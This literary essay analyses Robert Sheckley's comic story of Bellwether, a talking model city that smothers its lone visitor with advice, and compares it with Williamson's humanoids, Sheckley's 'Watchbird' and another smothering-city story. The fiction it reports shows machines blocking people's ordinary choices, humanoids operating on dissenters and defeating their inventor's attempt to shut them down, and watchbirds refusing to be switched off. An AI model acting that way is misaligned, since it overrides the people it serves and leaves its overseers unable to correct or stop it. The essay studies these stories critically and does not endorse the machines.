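# Robert Sheckley's "Street of Dreams, Feet of Clay" and its over-protective city

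## The story, its author and its place in Dimension of Miracles

"Street of Dreams, Feet of Clay" is a comic science fiction story by the American writer Robert Sheckley (1928–2005). It is about Bellwether, a talking, fully automated model city in New Jersey. The city has everything a resident could want, but nobody lives there, so when a New Yorker named Carmody wanders in, it devotes itself to looking after him. The New York science fiction magazine *Galaxy* published the story in February 1968, and four months later the Bellwether episode appeared as two chapters of Sheckley's novel *Dimension of Miracles*.

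Sheckley's plot is slight. In *Dimensión de Milagros* (1968), Norma B. de López's Spanish translation of the novel, Carmody strolls into a spotless, empty town, where a voice behind his shoulder introduces itself as the city, Bellwether. It gloomily explains that its inhabitants all left after some unfortunate misunderstandings, and it invites him to stay. He sleeps well in a hotel bridal suite and takes an exhausting tour, then finds he cannot decline fruit, doze in a chair, smoke or drop a sweet wrapper without hearing the city's advice. The advice is mostly sound, but by the second evening it has made him feel guilty, grubby and always in the wrong. He shouts for outside help and vanishes while the city is still asking how it has failed him.

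Sheckley jokes about expert planning by giving the city, Bellwether, a long list of prestigious backers. A joint study group from Yale and Chicago conceived it on a Rockefeller grant. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out most of the practical details, Princeton and the RAND Corporation (a policy think tank) supplied some special parts, and General Electric built it. The Ford Foundation helped to pay, along with other institutions that Bellwether is not free to name. The city's nagging voice is part of the joke, because the planners added it in response to complaints. Inhabitants of earlier model cities hated living in a place that did things to them in silence, which felt huge, domineering and soulless. The planners therefore gave Bellwether an artificial consciousness so that it and its occupants could reason together.

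### Sheckley before 1968

Sheckley grew up in Maplewood, New Jersey, served with the US Army in Korea and graduated from New York University in 1951. He began freelancing that year, according to the reference entry *Sheckley, Robert 1928-*, and his first story, "Final Examination", went to the magazine *Imagination*. Over the next few years he made his name in the science fiction magazines with short, quick, satirical stories, usually about a reasonable man caught in a system that works exactly as its makers intended. "A Ticket to Tranai" is typical. Its utopia suits human nature as it really is, but has dreadful drawbacks.

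*Galaxy* was one of his main markets. In April 1953 it ran "Seventh Victim", which became the film *The 10th Victim* in 1965. The July contents page of *Galaxy* (1956) lists two of his stories, "All the Things You Are" under his own name and "Bad Medicine" under his pseudonym Finn O'Donnevan. In "Bad Medicine" a man gets therapy from a machine meant for Martians, so Sheckley had already written about a helpful device that misunderstands its patient a dozen years before Bellwether.

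By the mid-1960s Sheckley was also writing loose, episodic novels. In *Mindswap* a man exchanges minds with a Martian because it is the cheapest way to travel, and reality becomes unstable around him. SF Encyclopedia's *Sheckley, Robert* treats the novels of this period as the end of his "easy years", with *Dimension of Miracles* coming just after. He later edited fiction for the magazine *Omni* and, in 1982, was a visiting scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which he had made one of Bellwether's fictional designers fourteen years earlier.

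### The first printing and the 1967 date

The story first appeared in the February 1968 issue of *Galaxy* (volume 26, number 3), edited by Frederik Pohl. Author Wars' bibliographic entry, *Galaxy Magazine, February 1968*, describes a 196-page digest priced at sixty cents and gives the magazine's average circulation that year as 74,700. *Galaxy* was then published every two months.

Some bibliographies date the story to 1967. Author Wars' *Street of Dreams, Feet of Clay* does so even though it lists the February 1968 *Galaxy* among the printings. Worlds Without End's *World's Best Science Fiction*, which lists the contents of a 1969 anthology, also gives 1967 for Sheckley's story and 1968 for the stories that follow it. The 1967 date is probably the magazine's copyright year, so it doesn't imply a lost earlier printing. American magazines went on sale well before their cover dates, and a February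 issue of a bimonthly would have reached newsstands around the turn of the year with a 1967 copyright.

### Carmody's search for the right Earth

Dell published *Dimension of Miracles* as a 190-page paperback priced at fifty cents, and Author Wars' *Dimension of Miracles* quotes the book's printing line as "First Printing — June 1968". The novel's hero, Tom Carmody, is a melancholy office worker, and Open Road Media's *Dimension of Miracles* calls him a civil servant. A messenger bursts into his apartment to announce that he has won the Intergalactic Lottery. He won by mistake, but he reaches the Galactic Centre and collects the Prize, a talkative, shape-changing object, before anyone corrects the error. Nobody there can send him home, because he lacks the homing instinct of travelling species. His removal from Earth has also created a predator whose only food is Carmody, and it follows him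 from world to world in disguise.

Carmody's return to Earth is a problem in three parts, which the novel calls Where, When and Which. According to EBSCO's summary, a planet-builder named Maudsley solves the first by putting Carmody on an Earth in the right place, but leaves him to find the right time and version, and he lands among talking tyrannosaurs in the Mesozoic. He next meets Clyde Beedle Seethwright of the Galactic Placement Service, who thinks the When is manageable but the Which is awkward, because there are too many possible Earths to try in one lifetime. Seethwright's staff have picked out the most likely ones, but only Carmody can recognise his own, and he has to live in each one to find out. If it is the wrong one, he calls and Seethwright moves him to another.

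Bellwether is the first Earth on Seethwright's list.

| Chapters | The Earth | How Carmody's visit ends |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | The Mesozoic, with a hospitable family of tyrannosaurs | The predator arrives as a tax inspector with its knees on backwards; Carmody walks off and Seethwright's office collects him |
| 22–23 | Bellwether | Carmody calls Seethwright on the second evening |
| 24 | A New York whose subway station is the predator's mouth | Seethwright pulls him out and scolds him |
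| 25–26 | A New York where people converse in advertising slogans and rise by what they buy | Carmody calls, having half forgotten that he is a visitor |
| 27 | Maplewood, with film stars for townspeople and an orchestra playing somewhere | Carmody calls as the smiling crowd closes in |
| 28 | Riverside Drive, New York | He believes that he is home |

According to the blurb of the Spanish edition, Carmody finally rejects every Earth, and in doing so finds the possibility of a different future.

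Bellwether's place in this list affects how the episode reads. Just before it, Seethwright tells Carmody that whatever helps him will act openly, while whatever means him harm will come in secret, through disguises and dreams. Carmody walks into Bellwether ready to run if anything looks out of place, but by that rule nothing does. The city says at once what it is. It is vague about why its people left, but it wants to help him and does so in plain view. The rule works well enough on the next Earth, where the subway station is a straightforward trap, but it doesn't protect him from a helper who is sincere and unbearable.

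A smaller thread in the two chapters is Carmody's loss of self-respect. When the voice first speaks, he is more irritated than afraid. He has met one cosmic power after another and is tired of gasping at them, and Sheckley remarks that self-respect is one of the few things he has left. So he answers the city with studied boredom. A day later, when he calls for Seethwright, his self-respect has gone. EBSCO likens the city to "a smothering mother", and Hachette advertises *Dimension of Miracles* with a perfect city that smothers its residents with motherly love, though the city has no residents left when Carmody arrives.

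### The magazine version and the novel version

In the novel version, Carmody's arrival and departure both depend on Seethwright. Seethwright presses a button on his desk, and Carmody sees the town half a kilometre away across a well-kept plain. He is there to test whether this is home. He never wins the argument with Bellwether or walks out of the city, although the earlier inhabitants evidently managed to leave. Instead, he shouts that it is the wrong Earth and is immediately transported, not home, but to the false New York with the predator inside it.

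None of this necessarily applies to the magazine version. Readers of *Galaxy* in February 1968 had not read the novel's twenty-one earlier chapters about the lottery, the Prize and the predator, so the story had to bring a New Yorker to the city, and separate him from it, in ways that made sense without them. The call to Seethwright is evidence only about the novel, and any account of how the magazine version opens and ends has to come from the magazine text.

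It is not known whether Sheckley wrote the story or the novel first. They were published only four months apart, and a paperback due in June could easily have been in manuscript before the February issue went to press. The two Bellwether chapters need little from the rest of the book, apart from the arrival, the rescue and a few remarks about the wonders of the galaxy. The Prize, Carmody's constant companion, is missing from them. When it reappears in chapter 24, as an umbrella, Carmody asks where it was while he was in the model city, and it replies that it was on holiday, as its contract allows. Sheckley could have fitted a finished story into the novel and added the holiday to explain the Prize's absence, or he could have planned a scene for two voices, sent the Prize away, and later extracted the scene for Pohl.

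### The title

The title belongs to the story alone, since the novel's chapters have only numbers. The city's name, Bellwether, is an old farming word. A wether is a castrated ram, and shepherds used to hang a bell on one so that the flock would follow it and they could hear where the flock was. The word later came to mean anything that leads a trend or shows which way things are heading. The name suits a model city, which exists to show other cities how to live, though it is slightly cruel for one whose inhabitants have left.

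"Feet of clay" comes from the Book of Daniel, in which King Nebuchadnezzar dreams of a great statue with a gold head, silver chest, bronze belly, iron legs, and feet of iron mixed with clay. A stone strikes the feet and the statue collapses. The phrase now means a hidden weakness in someone or something admired. Sheckley may have put dreams in the first half of his title because the biblical statue appears in one, though "street of dreams" was already a familiar phrase. Bellwether, the city, comes close to naming its own weakness. When it explains how a city and its people can improve each other through continual dialogue, Carmody points out that there is nobody there to have the dialogue with, and the city concedes that this is the one defect in the scheme.

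### Paternalism and coercion

Carmody's complaint against Bellwether is hard to state exactly, but two terms from moral philosophy help. The first, *paternalism*, means interfering with a person's choices, without their consent, for their own good. A woman who hides her husband's cigarettes because she is worried about his lungs is acting paternalistically. She would not be if he had asked her to hide them, because he would have consented, or if she hid them because she hated the smell, because she would be doing it for her own benefit.

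*Coercion* means removing or blocking a choice by force or threat, as when a mugger demands a wallet at knifepoint. The mugger isn't acting for his victim's good, so coercion need not be paternalistic. Paternalism can also occur without coercion, as with the hidden cigarettes, which involve only stealth. When the state fines a driver for not wearing a seat belt, it is both coercive and paternalistic. Advice, nagging and appeals to guilt aren't coercion on this definition, because the person can still go ahead. Whether they are paternalistic is less clear, and depends on how much pressure counts as interfering with a choice.

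Bellwether relies on the distinction between forcing and advising. When Carmody, on his third cigarette in five minutes, tells the city to stop bothering him, it asks whether it has ever tried to force him to do anything or has merely advised him. Carmody concedes that it may have only advised him, but objects that it talks too much.

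## How Bellwether's care becomes control

Carmody makes that complaint about a day after he arrives, and he likes the city for much of that day. In the novel version, Bellwether is at first a good host who wants compliments, and it starts correcting him only after lunch on the second day. From then on, almost everything he does to escape its attention gives it something new to attend to.

### A host in search of a guest

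Bellwether begins all at once with a small square, like an Italian hill town, without the usual fringe of petrol stations and motels. In the square is a fountain in which a marble boy holds a dolphin. The city first tells Carmody that it hopes he likes the fountain, which it made itself. It explains that a true artist uses whatever seems necessary, whether the idea is a thousand years old or a second old. When Carmody turns to shake hands and finds nobody there, the city apologises for alarming him.

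Carmody strolls about looking in shop windows, deliberately unimpressed, until the city can't bear it and asks what he thinks. He says it is all right. When Bellwether objects to such faint praise, he says that anyone who has seen one city has seen them all. Bellwether resents this because it considers itself unique. Carmody lists what he has seen, including Greek statues, a row of Tudor houses and a hot-dog stand shaped like a tugboat, and asks what is original about that. Bellwether replies that the combination is original, and that the old styles are quite proper in a well-made machine for living. The phrase, an odd boast for a city with no residents, echoes the architect Le Corbusier, who called a house a machine for living in.

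At this stage Bellwether has noticed only that its visitor, Carmody, won't praise it, and it responds by feeding him. It takes him to an 1890s-style café with Tiffany lamps and a player piano, serves him a cappuccino, and asks if it is good. Carmody says it is very good. The city, proud of its coffee and its cooking, then offers him an omelette or a soufflé. He firmly says no and the city drops the subject, but after this a plain no is never enough to settle a question about food.

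When Carmody asks where everyone is, the city pauses, then blames a breakdown in relations between the municipality and the community. It suspects that troublemakers were involved. He asks exactly what happened, but Bellwether doesn't know and immediately asks him to stay. It says he looks tired from travelling and would have the most modern of cities entirely at his service. Carmody is intrigued but a little apprehensive, and he still wants to know why the people left. Nobody ever tells him, but what happens the next day probably explains it.

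### Obligations on both sides

Carmody and Bellwether get along best in the morning. He has slept well, and a Haydn quartet plays while he eats breakfast on the terrace. The air is so pleasant that he wouldn't have guessed it was filtered if the city hadn't told him. He says that he likes Bellwether. The city, which has no other occupants, tells him about its artificial consciousness and promises that a city and its occupants can modify each other without serious loss of individuality.

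Carmody agrees that Bellwether has him, and wonders why the words sound so disagreeable. The city replies that he has it too, and that a reciprocal relationship is the only kind worth having. It will show him round, and then he can settle in and "regularise" himself. When Carmody questions that word, the embarrassed city blames unfortunate scientific jargon but keeps the idea. It says that a reciprocal relationship creates obligations for both parties, and that surely he sees it could not be otherwise. Carmody suggests that a laissez-faire relationship might be an exception. Bellwether tries to avoid those because it thinks that leaving people alone becomes an attitude to feelings and causes emotional harm.

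By this point Carmody has accepted only some coffee, a bed, and breakfast. He hasn't agreed to any duties, and Bellwether doesn't say what they are. It assumes that he has entered into the arrangement by enjoying its hospitality, and it acts on that assumption for the rest of the day.

Bellwether first takes Carmody on a tour of the power plant, the water purification system, the playground, the old people's hall, the bowling alley and the go-kart track. His feet hurt and he wants to stop, but the city insists on showing him everything, including a five-storey American Express building, a Portuguese synagogue and a statue of the inventor Buckminster Fuller. Carmody concludes that beauty is in the eye of the beholder, except for a small part of it that is in his feet. Although the city will be worrying about his neck and lungs within hours, it is much slower to notice the discomforts it causes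 than those it can correct.

### A quarter of an orange

Carmody's lunch runs from pea soup to petits fours, and at the end he says he is, if anything, too full. The argument that follows takes about a page and shows how Bellwether turns care into control.

Bellwether keeps offering Carmody food after he refuses it. When he declines a little Gruyère, the city points out that cheese isn't filling and suggests Camembert. He says he couldn't manage it even if he wanted to, so it suggests fruit to refresh his palate. Carmody replies that his palate isn't what needs refreshing, but the city offers an apple, a pear, some grapes, and then cherries, which he refuses with three noes. It tells him that a meal isn't complete without fruit and that certain important vitamins are found only in fruit. It then offers to peel half an orange, since citrus takes up so little room, and finally offers a quarter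 with the pips removed.

Each time Carmody gives a reason for refusing food, Bellwether accepts it and adjusts the offer. When he is full, the city serves smaller portions and peels the fruit for him. This is considerate, but it also makes him look more unreasonable each time he refuses. Anyone might turn down a cheese course after a heavy lunch, but Carmody looks stubborn refusing a quarter of an orange when the city has already removed the seeds.

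Bellwether then changes its argument, saying it would feel better if Carmody ate some fruit because it has a compulsion to complete things. His refusal now affects someone besides himself. When he shouts, Bellwether tells him not to get excited and says that if he doesn't like the sort of food it serves, that is his own business. He protests that he liked the food very much, and it asks why, in that case, he won't have some fruit. A person can enjoy a meal and not want more, but the argument works on Carmody because Bellwether has shifted the question from his hunger to his gratitude, which he can prove only by eating.

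Carmody gives in and asks for a couple of grapes. The city hesitates because it does not want to force him. He has to say that nobody is forcing him, and the city asks whether he is quite sure, until he is yelling for the grapes he has spent the whole scene refusing. Bellwether then produces a magnificent bunch of muscatels, far more than he asked for, and he eats them all and finds them delicious.

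Sheckley gives Bellwether good manners, mostly decent arguments and excellent fruit, so Carmody can fairly object only to the conversation. The joke wouldn't work if the city were sinister or the grapes were poor. Carmody gets no peace by giving in, either. In the next exchange he has shut his eyes, and Bellwether asks what he is doing.

### Sleep, smoke and a sweet wrapper

Carmody is napping in his chair and asks Bellwether whether anything is wrong with that. The city says that napping is natural but objects to the chair, saying that he will get a stiff neck and that human anatomy isn't made for sleeping upright. Carmody says that he is comfortable. Bellwether tells him that he isn't really, and keeps recommending a sofa until he falls asleep, then wakes him to recommend it again.

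Carmody follows Bellwether's directions out of the restaurant and round a corner to a room set aside for dozing. The city directs him past the nearest sofa, which has a bad spring, to the best one at the back. Once he is on it, the city offers music, turns out the light, then offers a blanket, because sleepers often feel cold even at a controlled temperature. Carmody tells it to leave him alone. It does, after remarking that it isn't doing any of this for itself, since it never sleeps. After a long silence, the only one he gets all day, he sits up, wide awake. Bellwether tells him to relax his muscles one by one, starting with the big toe. It says that perhaps he wasn't as sleepy as he thought, but he might at least close his eyes and rest for its sake, which contradicts what it said a minute earlier.

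Bellwether's concern about smoking becomes control in the same way. When Carmody lights a cigarette on a small copy of Venice's Rialto Bridge, the city observes that he is smoking a lot and, as his medical adviser, mentions lung cancer. It suggests a pipe as a safer choice, or perhaps cigars. He likes neither and lights another cigarette, and the city counts them aloud. By the fourth in five minutes, he has almost insulted it but walked away instead. He later admits that he was on edge when he spoke sharply to the city, and it blames his smoking, though he may be smoking partly because he is nervous.

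Carmody's last mistake is to drop a chocolate wrapper on the spotless street. When he says it's only a bit of paper, Bellwether asks him to multiply it by a hundred thousand inhabitants and say what they would have. He answers that they would have a hundred thousand bits of paper, which doesn't amuse the city. Bellwether complains that he would be the first to object to a dirty street, yet he leaves the cleaning to a city that has everything else to run as well, day and night, Sundays included. This is a standard argument against littering, and it would be a good one if the city still had its hundred thousand inhabitants.

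Carmody bends to pick up the wrapper, but a mechanical arm shoots out of the nearest drain and takes it just before he can. Bellwether says that it is used to clearing up after people and doesn't expect thanks. Carmody thanks it twice, and it tells him not to mention it. When he asks why it brought the matter up, Bellwether says it was only thinking of him.

By now Carmody and the city are taking turns apologising. The city says that it is painful to care about someone and be insulted for it. He says that he hasn't insulted it, and it replies that he hasn't this time. It tells him to smoke as much as he wants, since they are his lungs, but when he lights up it calls this its own failure, and he begs it not to say such things. It admits that it can be over-zealous and says that the difficulty is that it is right. Carmody agrees that it is always right and keeps repeating the word until Bellwether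 warns him against getting worked up before bed and offers him a glass of milk. He declines, and it asks whether he is sure.

At this point Carmody covers his eyes and shouts for Seethwright. Hlavaty (2019), in *Dimension of Miracles by Robert Sheckley*, attributes his departure to too much warmth and comfort. That explanation fits the lunch better than this last scene, where the milk is almost the only comfort and the city otherwise reproaches him.

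### Whether Bellwether ever forces him

Bellwether almost never coerces Carmody. It locks no doors, confiscates no cigarettes and makes no threats, and it keeps serving him food while they quarrel. When he walks out of the dozing room and off the bridge, it doesn't try to stop him, although its voice follows him. The tour is a doubtful case, because the city keeps him on his sore feet long after he wants to stop, but it does so by insisting, and he could presumably have sat down.

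The mechanical arm is the other doubtful case, and a stranger one. Bellwether has just scolded Carmody for not clearing up his own mess, but when he tries to obey, the arm stops him from picking up the sweet wrapper. This is the only time the city physically gets in his way. If he picked up the wrapper, the matter would be closed and the city would lose a grievance. "Coercion" is too strong a word, because the arm doesn't touch him and the liberty he loses is small, but it does take away his chance to put himself in the right.

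The nap is the clearest case of paternalism. Carmody has said that he is comfortable and wants to stay in his chair, but Bellwether wakes him for the good of his neck. A man can keep smoking through a lecture, but he can't sleep while somebody says his name, so the city's polite voice is enough to end the nap.

It is harder to say whether Bellwether controls Carmody's smoking. He lights every cigarette he wants to, and the warnings are the sort a doctor might give, but the city now counts each cigarette and quarrels with him a little over it. People who think only lost options matter will say he is still free, while those who think pressure can amount to interference will ask how strong it is and how long it lasts. Here, it lasts as long as he is in the city.

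Some of Bellwether's other complaints are not paternalistic. Its complaint about the wrapper concerns shared streets and who has to clean them. It first wants Carmody to eat fruit for the vitamins, but ends by appealing to its own peace of mind, which is closer to hiding a husband's cigarettes because of the smell than to protecting his health. Bellwether moves between his good and its own feelings without seeming to notice, which is largely why he can't answer it. He hurts its feelings if he says his health is his own affair, and he has to eat the grapes to spare them.

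### Consent, and the way out

The city has a fair defence. The US Surgeon General had reported the link between smoking and lung cancer four years before the book came out, so Bellwether is right about the danger, though it is wrong about the vitamins, which vegetables also supply. Carmody drinks its coffee, sleeps in its bridal suite and finishes its grapes, apparently free of charge. He is also rude, and was so before the city gave him any cause. He knew by the end of the first hour that the city talked, so having stayed the night, he has little ground for complaint when it talks at breakfast.

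Carmody is a guest who changes his mind and says so. He tells Bellwether to leave him alone on the sofa, and again on the bridge. When it asks whether he really wants it to watch him destroy himself without saying a word, he says yes. It replies that he can't be serious. People may act against their own interests, it says, but a machine is not allowed to be so perverse, and so it has an ethical imperative to speak. Bellwether is claiming a duty to object to his smoking, not a right to stop him, and since that duty doesn't come from Carmody, he can't release Bellwether from it.

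Carmody's small refusals sometimes succeed. When he declines music on the sofa, the city says that he may please himself. But he can't stop the next offer, because Bellwether learns something from each refusal about what to try instead. He also has no privacy. The city is present in every room and street, and it knows when his eyes are shut and how many minutes have passed since his last cigarette. To get an hour to himself he would have to ask for it, which would start another conversation.

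Carmody never tests whether he could simply walk out. Sheckley mentions no wall, and the earlier inhabitants all got away, which suggests that the city either would not or could not hold them. In the novel version, the city has no time to oppose his exit. It asks whom he is shouting at, then how it has failed him, and he is gone. It would probably have pleaded with him and asked whether he had eaten, since nothing in its behaviour suggests that it would have used the mechanical arm on him.

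Bellwether has reason to plead with Carmody, because it needs him much more than he needs it. He wants a bed for the night and, beyond that, his own Earth. Bellwether needs an occupant for the dialogue its planners made it to hold, and someone to admire its fountain. It asks for his opinion of the café, the coffee and the little Rialto Bridge, and his deliberate indifference on the first day can only have made it more eager for his approval. If it was meant for the hundred thousand inhabitants it mentions, Carmody is receiving the attention intended for all of them. A full population might have spread that attention thinly enough for people to bear, although Bellwether presumably had more inhabitants once, and they left.

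## Bellwether beside Williamson's humanoids and other protective machines

About twenty years before Bellwether, the American writer Jack Williamson imagined machines that are just as anxious to look after people but, unlike the city, never let anyone leave. His novelette "With Folded Hands" came out in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, and Bova's *The SF Hall of Fame Volume Two A* reprints it.

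### The humanoids come to Two Rivers

Underhill, who sells household androids in the small town of Two Rivers, is walking home when he finds a glittering new showroom on a vacant lot. The robots inside call themselves humanoids. They are small, black and graceful, with blank steel eyes, and each wears a yellow plate bearing the Prime Directive that governs everything they do, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They are really one machine, because a single brain on a distant planet, Wing IV, controls them all.

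The humanoids enter the town as a business. They hand out a glossy booklet, ask for no down payment and offer every household a free trial. Anyone who wants the full service must sign over all his property to their company, the Humanoid Institute. When Underhill refuses, a humanoid politely tells him that he has no real choice and suggests he consult his lawyer. One of his salesmen quits because his new humanoid says he no longer has to work. The bank, impressed by the humanoids' large deposit, calls in Underhill's loans, and when he goes back to plead for time, he finds humanoids at the counters. The judges and lawyers have humanoid assistants too, so his bankruptcy takes only days. A humanoid then drives the bulldozer that knocks down his shop.

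At home, Underhill's wife, Aurora, has already accepted the free trial. The humanoid has cleaned the house, done her hair and cooked a magnificent dinner, and it says that it can't leave unless she asks it to. Underhill tries to persuade her to send it away, but she starts to cry and he gives in. The humanoids get her consent, but before she knows what she is accepting. When she later begs to be rid of them, Underhill tells her it is impossible, and the humanoid adds that it will serve them forever.

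By then the humanoids have taken away most of what she enjoyed. She may not sew or drive, and she may not cook because stoves are hot and knives are sharp. They remove her novels because the characters are unhappy and in danger, and her sweets because the slightest excess weight shortens life. Her son, Frank, loses his football, skates and pocketknife. Even wooden blocks are too hard and might splinter, so the humanoids make plastic ones. Underhill can't open his own bathroom door or work the taps, in case somebody drowns himself. His daughter, Gay, is still allowed to play the violin, but she gives it up because she will never play as well as her humanoid teacher, however hard she practises.

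Aurora's lodger, a sick old man named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. His discoveries in physics had led to weapons that ruined Wing IV, and he had lost faith in people, so he set out to build robots that nobody could use for war or crime. He designed the central brain to defend the Prime Directive against all human meddling. He began to have doubts only when a stranger crossed a volcanic wilderness to kill him. The humanoids then told him that many people had needed brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis to make them happy. They operated on the stranger too, and afterwards he grinned at Sledge from his bed and whispered that he liked the humanoids. Sledge tried to change the directive so that people could take risks and live with the consequences, but his machines overpowered him and shipped him off the planet.

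Sledge has been on the run for nearly fifty years when he and Underhill secretly build a device that should make the seas of Wing IV explode and destroy the brain. They aim it, switch it on, and look out of the window to see the humanoids still working on a roof. The machines have known about the plan all along. They shielded the brain and let Sledge finish because they wanted his device as a new source of power.

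Sledge collapses. When he made the humanoids, he ordered them neither to help nor to hinder him unless he asked, so the one in the room doesn't move to catch him. He gives up his exemption, and they treat him. The next day he is pink and cheerful in a hospital bed, with a bandage on the back of his head. A humanoid says it has removed a tumour that had made him imagine that he invented the humanoids and disliked the Prime Directive. On the drive home, the humanoid at the wheel asks Underhill why he is shaking. He says he has just discovered that he is perfectly happy, and that it won't have to operate on him. He sits with his hands folded on his knees, with nothing left to do.

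### Williamson on where the story came from

Williamson gave two explanations of the story in conversations that McCaffery published as *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (1991). He wrote it just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made people wonder whether well-meant inventions might end in disaster. He had also been working on a fragment about an astronaut whose robot companion could stand heat, cold and radiation that would kill a man, which made him think about the many ways people are inferior to machines. He wrote in his notes that "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive".

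The other explanation goes back to his infancy. Williamson spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the Sierra Madre, in a house with a mud floor and curtains instead of doors. His mother was afraid of scorpions, mountain lions, bears and kidnappers, and she kept him too long in a crib his father had built. He told McCaffery that he felt over-protected by people he loved and so couldn't hate, and that this left him deeply distrustful of benevolent protection.

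The notes are better evidence of what he had in mind in 1947. Williamson said that he saw the connection with his childhood only much later, and he brought it up after McCaffery had suggested that the story was about a child rebelling against its mother. He had also spent two years in psychoanalysis and still considered himself a Freudian, so he was likely to look for an explanation in his early childhood. The two accounts are compatible, since the bomb could have given him the subject and his time in the crib could explain the strength of feeling.

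### The humanoids and Bellwether compared

The humanoids protect people because Sledge built the Prime Directive into their brain, and they would go on doing it even if every human being hated them. They never take offence. When Underhill storms round his desk at one, it stands and waits, and the one that stops Sledge from blowing up their planet isn't angry with him. Bellwether's feelings are easily hurt, and Carmody has to worry about them, while Underhill can detest the humanoids without guilt. Williamson's memory of being unable to hate the people who confined him fits Carmody better than it fits Underhill.

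The humanoids have far more power to compel people than Bellwether does. They can bankrupt a man, demolish his shop, take his tools and cut into his brain, while Bellwether has a voice and a mechanical arm that picks up litter. The humanoids take away Aurora's sweets altogether, but Bellwether lets Carmody eat his chocolate and objects only when he drops the wrapper.

Yet the humanoids and Bellwether both want people's consent. The humanoids keep asking Underhill for his signature, though they don't need it, and as Sledge lies gasping on the floor, one of them asks whether he wishes to accept their total service. Bellwether won't produce the grapes until Carmody has assured it that nobody is forcing him to eat them. Sledge can hardly breathe and Carmody has run out of ways to refuse, so neither man's answer is much evidence of what he would have chosen if the machine had left him alone.

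Bellwether is one town on a plain, and its attention presumably stops at the last house, so Carmody needs only to leave town to escape it. The humanoids are spreading to every inhabited planet, and the one that defeats Sledge looks forward to serving people on every world of every star. When young Frank runs away, a humanoid recognises him on the road and takes him back to school. Sledge gets much further, but on each planet he can only wait for the humanoids to arrive.

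Both stories end with a machine anxiously asking a man what is wrong. In Williamson's quiet, horrible ending, Underhill has to answer, and he says he is happy because the truth would put him on the operating table. In the novel version of Sheckley's story, Carmody gets away without answering. Sheckley leaves the city baffled and a little pathetic, and the reader can feel sorry for it, which is hard to do with the humanoids.

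Because Williamson's machines can alter people, he can show a form of care that Sheckley can't, one that treats unhappiness as a fault in the patient. Once the humanoids have finished with Two Rivers, everybody there will say they are content, and most of them will mean it. The absence of complaints will prove nothing, because nobody will be left to complain. Bellwether doesn't alter its residents, and its empty streets are evidence that something went wrong, even if the city can't work out what. Sheckley's story also covers only a two-day visit, which is too short to show the kind of damage done to Gay, who loses her reason to practise the violin without anyone pressing her to stop.

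Williamson's humanoids steal, lie and operate on people against their will, so readers can finish the story believing that gentler machines would have been fine. Underhill complains that "You can smother men with too much care", but by then he has much more than care to complain about. Sheckley's Bellwether is gentler, and Carmody still can't bear it. His case is weaker, though, because he has only missed a nap and become angry. It isn't absurd to think he should put up with the city for the sake of the cooking.

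### Whether Sheckley had Williamson in mind

Sheckley could easily have known "With Folded Hands". According to Tangent Online's *Dimension X*, Williamson's expanded version ran as a serial in *Astounding* in 1948 and came out the next year as a book, *The Humanoids*, and the radio series *Dimension X* broadcast the original story in April 1950. Sheckley began selling to the science fiction magazines soon afterwards. His colleagues admired the story. Bova reports in *Science Fiction Hall of Fame* that members of the Science Fiction Writers of America voted it among the top ten of seventy-six longer stories from before 1966.

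It would also be normal for one science fiction writer to answer another. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, says that the genre tends to work this way, and reads "With Folded Hands" as a reply to Isaac Asimov. Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround" had set out his Three Laws of Robotics, which make robots protect and obey people. Williamson kept the benevolent robots but looked at them from a different perspective.

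Bellwether could be another response to Williamson's humanoids, but a shared theme isn't enough to show influence. The likeliest hint is the silence of the earlier model cities, which might remind a reader of how the humanoids silently put up a palace across the alley. But the humanoids talk to their human charges all the time, and Sheckley could have learned about overly insistent hosts from ordinary life. He had also written about a protective machine fifteen years earlier.

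### "Watchbird" and the meaning of murder

Sheckley's *Watchbird*, published in the February 1953 *Galaxy*, is about flying machines that prevent murder. Most murderers give off unusual brain waves and glandular secretions just before they strike, and a watchbird can detect these from the air and knock the attacker down with an electric shock. That would stop about seventy per cent of murders. To catch the rest, the makers add circuits that let the watchbirds learn new signs of murder and pass them on to one another. Gelsen, one of the manufacturers, is uneasy about this, but he can't say exactly why, and the government goes ahead.

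At first the watchbirds work well. They stop a panicky thief from shooting a grocer, then a hired killer who feels nothing and so gives off no signals. Violent crime falls by half, then by half again. The trouble lies in the engineers' definition of murder as violence that stops the functions of "a living organism". A watchbird knocks out a slaughterhouse worker, and another breaks up an execution. Soon they are protecting horses from whips, fish from fishermen and a fly from an old man with a rolled newspaper, who dies of the shock.

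The watchbirds then conclude that they are alive themselves, so nobody can switch them off for repairs. They decide that cars are alive too, and knock a driver back in his seat when he tries to turn off his engine. They stop farmers from ploughing because they consider the Earth an organism, and from harvesting because wheat is one too. People begin to starve, but the watchbirds take no notice because starvation isn't an act that anyone commits.

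Theory and Practice's *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley* attributes the catastrophe to learning combined with literal-mindedness. That explanation fits the cattle, which are living organisms, but a watchbird defending a parked car has gone well beyond anything its makers wrote. Gelsen's chief engineer, Macintyre, thinks they should have qualified the definition and that he can still design a circuit to restrict it. Gelsen replies that they would first have to know what murder is, and why, and that if they knew, they wouldn't need the watchbirds.

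Bellwether makes a different kind of mistake, which is that it can't judge when to stop talking. It understands what a cigarette is and what one does to the lungs, and a better definition of health wouldn't make it any easier to live with. It also gets upset when people fail to do something, even if they only leave a quarter of an orange uneaten, while the watchbirds ignore a famine. The watchbirds are mostly not paternalistic, since they protect victims from attackers, whereas Bellwether protects Carmody from himself. The exception is a watchbird that drives a surgeon away from the first incision and stands guard while the patient dies.

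Before things go wrong, Gelsen wonders aloud whether people want an "electronic father". Afterwards he suggests admitting the mistake and letting the watchbirds wear out, which would take up to a year. The government instead builds Hawks, armoured machines that learn even faster and hunt watchbirds. In the last lines a Hawk discovers that there are other living things to kill. Sheckley is far grimmer here than in the Bellwether chapters, though both mock confident experts.

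### A city that nobody leaves

Ray Banks's "The City That Loves You" appeared in the March 1969 issue of *Galaxy*, thirteen months after Sheckley's story and under the same editor. Wormser, a sociologist from Earth, has lived for five years in Reflex, a city on a planet near Alpha Centauri. He wakes every morning to a sign announcing that the city is his father. His suit cleans him, his breakfast arrives just as he imagined it, and radio waves diagnose his illnesses before he feels them. The city also reads his thoughts, granting his harmless wishes and sending him to a clinic for harmful ones. If he neglects his work, he feels something like a dull toothache until he resumes it.

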